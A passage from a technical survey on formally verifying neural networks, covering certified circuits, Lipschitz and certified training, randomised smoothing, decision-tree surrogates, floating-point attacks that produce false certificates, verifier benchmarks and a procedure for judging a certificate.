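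The third proof loses much more because small unexplained terms in different parts of the model might all push towards a wrong answer. They rarely do in practice, but ruling this out requires understanding how they combine. In a related strategy, using a cruder bound on one leftover matrix lowered the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%, which is vacuous. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of unexplained errors as the main obstacle. A model with many layers would have many more such terms.

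### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe produces a certain behaviour. To test one, they usually fix all the other components at constant values and check on sample inputs that the outputs hardly change. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the match throughout an input region instead. Their condition is

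‖circuit(x) − network(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the region,

so here δ is a proved limit on the remainder. They connect the network and the circuit to the same inputs and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. Starting from the full network, their program removes one component at a time and keeps the removal only if the proof still succeeds.

The table compares this with a sample-based version of the same procedure on four kinds of image network. A component is a single unit in the digit networks and an image filter in the others.

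| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition throughout | Average size, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiway | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the proved circuits met the condition, and they needed only one to three more components on average. Most of the sampled circuits therefore seemed to match the network but failed somewhere close to the tested inputs.

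The proof covers only circuits with the other components fixed at zero. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues let those components take any value they could have for inputs in the region. Circuits found by fixing the other components at zero or at their average values met this stricter condition in 33% to 63% of cases, and the proved circuits always met it.

A proved match also doesn't mean that every component in the circuit is necessary. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three components, which are y, x and −x. Removing either of the last two changes the result, but removing both leaves it the same. A program that tests one removal at a time would keep all three, although the first alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which their procedure avoids this problem.

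In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a different property, the stability of circuit discovery, and leave out components whose selection is unstable. Their examples are also image classifiers. Stability makes a circuit more credible as an explanation but does not limit how far the circuit's output can be from the network's.

Applying Hadad and colleagues' check to a language model would require a verifier that can handle a much larger network and a region of embeddings wide enough to contain more than one prompt. Bounds on attention become looser as that region grows.

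## Changing the network or deploying the approximation instead

If no method can bound a trained network tightly enough, an engineer can train a different network or deploy something simpler. Any proof then applies only to the replacement. The replacement is usually less accurate or takes more computation.

### Penalising curvature

Taylor bounds are tight when a network has little curvature, so one option is to train for low curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network. They found that it greatly reduces the curvature of the loss ℓ, the measure of error that training minimises. To get the same effect directly, they added a penalty that compares the loss gradient at each training image x with the gradient a short step h away:

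‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²,

where z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly. The finite step lets the penalty register kinks that a ReLU network's Hessian misses.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the tangent plane's remainder itself:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all permitted changes δ.

An exact value of γ could serve as e in the transfer rule for the loss at x. But Qin and colleagues search for the maximum with a few gradient steps, so their value may be too low.

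Even an exact penalty would cover only the training images and their surroundings, while the network will run on other images. For example, suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers and the function is sin(2πx). Its second derivative is zero at every training input but exceeds 39 in between. A penalty that compares slopes across a finite step would detect this wave, but it would miss a wave whose period equals the step, because the slope is the same at both ends.

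Researchers therefore test such networks with attacks, which give only an upper limit on robustness because a better attack might lower accuracy further. When Qin and colleagues replaced a weak attack with a very strong one, accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.8% for their network and from 56.3% to 46.9% for an adversarially trained ReLU network.

Singla and Feizi's penalty, described earlier, avoids this problem because it acts on a curvature bound computed from the weights, which holds for every input. Entesari and colleagues propose a similar penalty and point out that if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the bound is just the sum of the layers' curvature constants. For four such tanh layers, the sum is at most 4 × 0.77 ≈ 3.1, compared with 370 for the earlier chain of four tanh(2x) layers.

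### Layers with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a constant of at most 1 itself. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this turns a classifier's scores into a proof. If the constant is L, the label cannot change within a distance of

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

Moving the input by r moves the vector of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most Lr. The gap between two scores shrinks most when one falls and the other rises by Lr/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2Lr. A single run of the network gives both scores, so comparing their gap with this bound doesn't require a verification program.

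A large gap is little evidence of robustness without a limit on L. On one photograph, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-limited network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

Many of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Ordinary training steps would break this property, so some methods compute the matrix from other numbers that training can adjust freely. For two inputs, the Cayley transform turns any number t into a rotation by 2 arctan t. Orthogonal matrices also remove a source of slack described earlier, because the norm of their product equals the product of their norms.

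In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labelled 92.7% of test images correctly. For 81.7% of the images, the label was correct and proved stable under changes of length up to 36/255. Entesari and colleagues had proved 47.16% at the same radius with their six-layer network. The LipNeXt network has 512 million parameters, and its training data included artificially generated images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, the largest model labelled 57.0% of images correctly, with 41.2% proved at the same radius.

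A certificate of this kind shows only that a label is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large certified radius. The method also restricts the architecture, because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image networks without attention. For text, they describe a method that measures distance by the number of token edits, so its certificates cover actual texts rather than embeddings that correspond to no word.

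### Training against the bounds

Certified training adjusts a network so that a verifier's bounds on it become tight. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare methods based on interval bound propagation, which pushes a box of possible values through the network layer by layer. The training loss uses the worst scores in the final box. One leading method, MTL-IBP, mixes this loss with the loss on attacked images:

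α × (loss on the worst scores in the box) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacked images).

A larger α usually increases the number of images on which the network can be proved robust and lowers ordinary accuracy. The training loss doesn't have to be sound. Another method, SABR, propagates a smaller box that leaves out part of the region. This doesn't make the final proof unsound, because α,β-CROWN checks the whole region after training.

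The table compares results on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in size, so small differences mean little.

| Training | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 per value | 94.9% | 0.0% | not given |
| Curvature penalty | 8/255 per value | 81.2% | 36.3% | not given |
| Local-linearity penalty | 8/255 per value | 86.3% | 52.8% | not given |
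| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | 8/255 per value | 54.2% | not given | 35.3% |
| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | 2/255 per value | 79.9% | not given | 64.5% |
| Lipschitz-limited layers | 36/255 in length | 92.7% | not given | 81.7% |

At 8/255, the provable network is about 40 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images. The last row looks much better partly because its region is a ball, and the largest box that fits inside it lets each value change by only 0.65/255, as calculated earlier.

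The certified-training figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse. They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled, since the oldest method they tested reached 35.4% certified accuracy once properly tuned.

### Choosing a different activation function

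Activation functions with low curvature allow Taylor bounds and can also help adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that they largely prevent robustness on new images from declining late in training. This finding is experimental and does not provide a bound for any particular network.

A bilinear layer has no activation function at all. It applies two weight matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry, which *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes as

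g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Each output of the layer is a product of two linear functions, so it is exactly a quadratic polynomial, and a second-order Taylor expansion around any point reproduces it everywhere. This leaves no approximation error to bound, unlike replacing a trained layer with a polynomial.

For example, if one row of W picks out x₁ and the matching row of V picks out x₂, the output is

x₁x₂ = ½a² − ½b², where a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

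Since a and b measure distance along perpendicular directions, the maximum on a ball of radius r around the origin is exactly ½r². Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) decompose trained layers this way in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* and find that a few directions often account for most of what a layer computes. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones.

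An exact polynomial can still be hard to bound. Each further bilinear layer doubles the degree, so ten layers can produce a polynomial of degree 1,024. Its slope also grows without limit far from the origin. In a language model, attention and normalisation are not polynomials, so only the bilinear layers have an exact polynomial form.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing keeps the network f and builds a new classifier around it. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before this label can change.

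Suppose there are two labels, and f returns label A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. Now move x by a distance r. The move makes noisy copies more likely on the side it heads towards, so the worst possible f returns the other label on that side only. It returns A wherever the noise in the direction of the move is below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. After the move, the share of copies with label A is

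Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more than two labels, if the second most common label has a share q, the radius is R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The formula holds for any f, regardless of its size or number of kinks. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so f itself might change its label at a distance of 0.01.

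We have to estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all the copies agree, this many samples can prove a radius of only about 3.8σ. The guarantee is stronger than DeepPAC's because only the estimate of p is uncertain. If that estimate is right, the label holds at every input in the ball, including any an adversary chooses.

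More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, as the ImageNet results show.

| Radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues proved robustness for 22.4% of images without sampling, using a version of their network with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. Smoothing had reached a higher percentage seven years earlier, but it takes more computation to run. A quick prediction from 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds, and the program gave no answer for 12% of the images.

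Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees for boxes. The largest box inside a ball of radius R has a half-width of only R/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For R = 0.64, the half-width is 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.42/255 for a photograph with 150,528 input values.

Other kinds of noise don't remove this limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable box shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For uniform noise drawn from a box, the limit shrinks faster, as 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for every method that uses only the probability of a correct label under noise. It mentions an algorithm that uses more information about f and certifies larger radii, but takes 100 times as long.

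Higher resolution can partly make up for the loss. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and cuts the noise to a quarter. If the smaller image is still recognisable, the larger one can tolerate four times the noise. Since √d is also four times as large, the half-width of the box stays the same.

### Deploying a decision tree

Engineers can also deploy the surrogate. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball's speed is above 2, and verification programs can handle trees much more easily than networks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which extracts a tree from a trained controller:

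1. Run the current controller and record the states it reaches, starting with the network itself.
2. Look up the network's action in every recorded state.
3. Fit a tree to these actions, giving more weight to states where a wrong action could lose more reward.
4. Repeat with the new tree as the controller, and keep the best tree at the end.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes can lead to states that the network would never reach.

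| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, described by seven numbers | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees achieved perfect rewards, and the fourth lost about 4%. For Atari Pong, it took less than three seconds per state to compute how far the state can change before the tree's action changes. On a comparable network, the verification program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

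Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the decision tree playing a simplified version of Pong never misses the ball. The verifier instead found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle moved back and forth and missed. Adding one question to the tree fixed the fault, and the proof then took less than five seconds.

The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. VIPER trains the tree to match the network on visited states and does not bound their disagreement elsewhere. A single different action can also change which states follow. Transferring the proof to the network would require showing that the two controllers act alike in every state that matters, which means verifying the network itself. Deploying the tree instead removes the need to do this.

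Trees can also grow too large for people to understand, even though they are explicit. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts trees with about 1,800 questions per agent at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) studies how to simplify decision-tree controllers.

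### Verifying what a model produces

Some proponents of provably safe AI would apply the same idea to much more capable systems. They doubt that it is worth trying to bound a large transformer. Instead, they would require it to write a program, a control policy or a small network for the task, along with a proof that this product meets stated safety requirements. They would allow the product to be used in dangerous settings only if the proof is valid. A separate program can check the proof, so the guarantee does not depend on trusting the model that wrote it. The guarantee covers only the product, and the model could still cause harm in other ways.

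Critics reply that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would make systems far less capable than unrestricted ones. Some tasks may have no small program that performs them well. Better automated theorem proving would make proofs easier to find but would not settle whether the requirements and the model of the world are right.

VIPER's proofs depend heavily on their models of the environment. The proof for simplified Pong assumes a ball that moves without friction, perfect bounces and a minimum vertical speed. For the cart and pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree returns the system to balance from a small region, but they replaced the equations of motion with a fifth-degree Taylor polynomial and did not bound its remainder. They note that a proof could account for this error. Even then, someone would have to test the original equations against the real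 machine.

The requirements can be wrong too. One of the ACAS Xu properties described earlier ruled out acceptable behaviour, and a badly chosen property could also allow dangerous behaviour. A car that steers by camera might be required to stop for pedestrians, but nobody has a formula that identifies every image containing a pedestrian.

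## Checking the bound and the software that computed it

The theorems behind sound bounds assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers round almost every result, both when they run the network and when they compute the bound, and the verification program can also contain bugs. A program based on a correct theorem can therefore issue a false certificate, a report that a claim is proved when the deployed network violates it.

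### How rounding changes an output

Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The 1 is lost in the first case because 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart. A layer may add hundreds of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders.

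In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding can make it decrease. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. The denominator should be 16.0000029, but the computer rounds it up to 16.0000038, which lowers the result.

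If the deployed network's output can differ from the exact one by up to ρ, the transfer rule requires a margin larger than e + ρ. For a small network in 32-bit arithmetic, ρ is usually tiny, so it hardly affects a claim with a margin of 0.30. But many verification programs report "proved" however small the margin is, and an attacker can look for cases where the margin is almost zero.

### Attacks on verified networks

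Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that the program MIPVerify had reported as robust. MIPVerify is an exact method in principle, but it relies on a solver that uses floating point. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
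3. Make random pixel changes of up to 0.0000002, keeping those that help, until the label changes.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same network arithmetic. They found a misclassified image inside the supposedly safe region in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of these, the network already misclassified the image from the second step. One implementation, a fast graphics-card method with larger rounding errors, failed on 32 of the 64 images, and the other four failed on between 8 and 18 each.

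CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false certificates. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates for the darkened images. Jia and Rinard then built a network to fool CROWN. In exact arithmetic, one score was always 0 and the other 0.0000001, so the label never changed, but rounding errors could push the first score above the second. Multiplying both scores by ten million would make them look ordinary.

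Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding errors in the verifier's solver to build networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed. Careful rounding in the verifier can prevent this, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the deployed one. They prove this for interval analysis and its variants, and report that their attack misleads every sound verifier they know of.

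Jia and Rinard point out that proving the claim for a slightly larger region guarantees nothing if the solver's own errors have no proved limit. A sounder remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. To cover the deployed network as well, the analysis has to allow for that network's number format and order of operations.

Another approach is to restrict the network to numbers on a coarse grid. If every activation and weight is a multiple of 0.01, each exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.0001. If the computed sum is off by less than 0.00005, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact value.

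### Verifying the code

A more direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance, either from how they built the programs or from exhaustive testing.

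On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Functions such as tanh were also difficult for them because the exact results depend on the mathematical library, but giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions barely helped. Most verifiers had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test set was released.

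### Planting counterexamples

Rounding attacks are delicate, whereas an ordinary bug can make a verifier badly wrong. Such bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows whether a difficult claim is true. In the 2023 competition, the program Marabou reported that it had proved every claim about a set of vision transformers, and no other program could refute any of the claims. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound.

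Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks to have known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They also included claims without planted counterexamples, so developers could not assume every claim was false.

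The researchers then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 gradient steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In two networks the researchers examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, measured by the largest change in any single input value.

Three verifiers reported proofs of claims that these counterexamples refute. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean. Both computed bounds with the same library, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 29 of 30 false claims about one tanh network and two vision transformers. Its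 developers suspected that its connection to an external solver was at fault, but the exact cause remains unknown.

### How the competition judges a wrong answer

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, so guessing gains points on average only if the guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. This discourages careless answers, but a program that is wrong once in 20 answers can still gain points. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample.

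Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network's output equals its input, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs from 0 to 1. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 is also permitted, and its output exceeds 1. Because the tolerance effectively changed the claim, the old rule could accept both one program's proof of the claim and another's counterexample of 1.00005.

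Ladner and colleagues explain that, since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the claim exactly, programs that reported a proof lose points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the program that found the input still gets its points, but the input no longer refutes a proof, so the other programs lose none. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. The rule makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on the software because the organisers' run also involves rounding.

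The table shows the penalties in the regular track in 2026. They cover both wrong answers and reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Program | Penalties | Where most or all occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from logic formulas |
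| ACT | 10 | Shifted digit images (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers are a poor measure of how many false proofs each program gave, because programs were also penalized for invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes many of the program's penalties to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single penalty was on a claim for which the results list no correct answer, so the cause was probably an invalid counterexample. A false proof is the more serious error because it can lead people to use an unsafe network, whereas an invalid counterexample raises a false alarm.

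The lack of a penalty is also weak evidence. SobolBox searches samples and cannot prove anything, but it answered all 21 claims about image generators and earned points for nine reported proofs. One of these was for a claim that α,β-CROWN could not settle.

Five programs had no penalties, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

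In the 2025 competition, every claim in SoundnessBench was false, as Kaulen and colleagues describe, so any reported proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version also contains true claims. α,β-CROWN refuted 45 of its 60 claims and Vibecheck refuted 39, so the best programs can now find many deliberately hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have given its program an advantage.

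### A procedure for the judge

Suppose a developer claims that a network's output never exceeds 1.00 in a region and submits a certificate with an upper bound of 0.97. A judge can test the certificate in four steps.

**1. Recomputing the bound.** The judge should use outward rounding or a second verification program. Outward rounding reveals a problem if it pushes the bound past the limit, for example from 0.9999999 to 1.0000004 when the limit is 1. Two programs contradict each other if one reports a proof and the other finds a valid counterexample. A different bound is not by itself a failure, since a bound of 1.20, for example, is just too loose to prove the claim.

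A second program used to check the bound should not share the first one's bounding code, because both may then make the same mistake, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did. Some verifiers also produce proofs that separate software can check. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

**2. Searching for counterexamples.** The judge should attack the deployed system on the hardware it will use. Good starting points are the corners of the region and any worst-case input the verifier identifies. A counterexample is an input inside the region whose output exceeds 1.00. An output of 1.30 on every machine suggests a bug or the wrong model file, while 1.0000001 on only one graphics card suggests rounding. Either output refutes the claim for the system that produced it. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence for the claim, since 206 planted counterexamples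 went undetected through millions of attack steps.

**3. The judge can compare the bound with the worst value found.** A highest tested output of 0.91 is consistent with the bound of 0.97, but an output of 0.98 would prove the bound false and can expose a faulty verifier, even though the network has not broken the limit of 1.00. To help locate the fault, the judge can also compare sampled values of the network's hidden units with the ranges computed for them. ACT makes such comparisons automatically. If the bound is far above the highest sampled output, the bound may be loose or the samples may have missed the maximum, so a large gap is not a failure.

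**4. The judge should confirm that the analysed file is the deployed model.** The judge should send the same raw inputs through the complete analysed system and the complete deployed system, then compare the outputs. If they differ by much more than rounding could explain, the certificate describes a different function from the deployed one. Matching files are not enough because, as Manino and colleagues note, the standard file format for exchanging networks leaves out many details of how the computer will run them.

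Comparing outputs can miss preprocessing errors. Suppose the deployed system divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, so a pixel change of 1/255 becomes a change of 4/255 at the network's input. If the certificate is meant to cover pixel changes of up to 1/255 but applies that limit at the network's input, the proved region is four times too narrow, even though the outputs match on every test image. The judge therefore has to trace the region's limits back to the raw input.

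Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, can change the outputs much more than ordinary rounding. Suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight. Rounding every weight to the nearest 0.01 changes each one by up to 0.005, so the output could shift by as much as 5. The errors usually mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the case where they don't. The judge should ask for a proof about the quantised network, or for a proved bound on its difference from the original. With such a bound, the original network is a surrogate for the quantised one, and the transfer rule applies.
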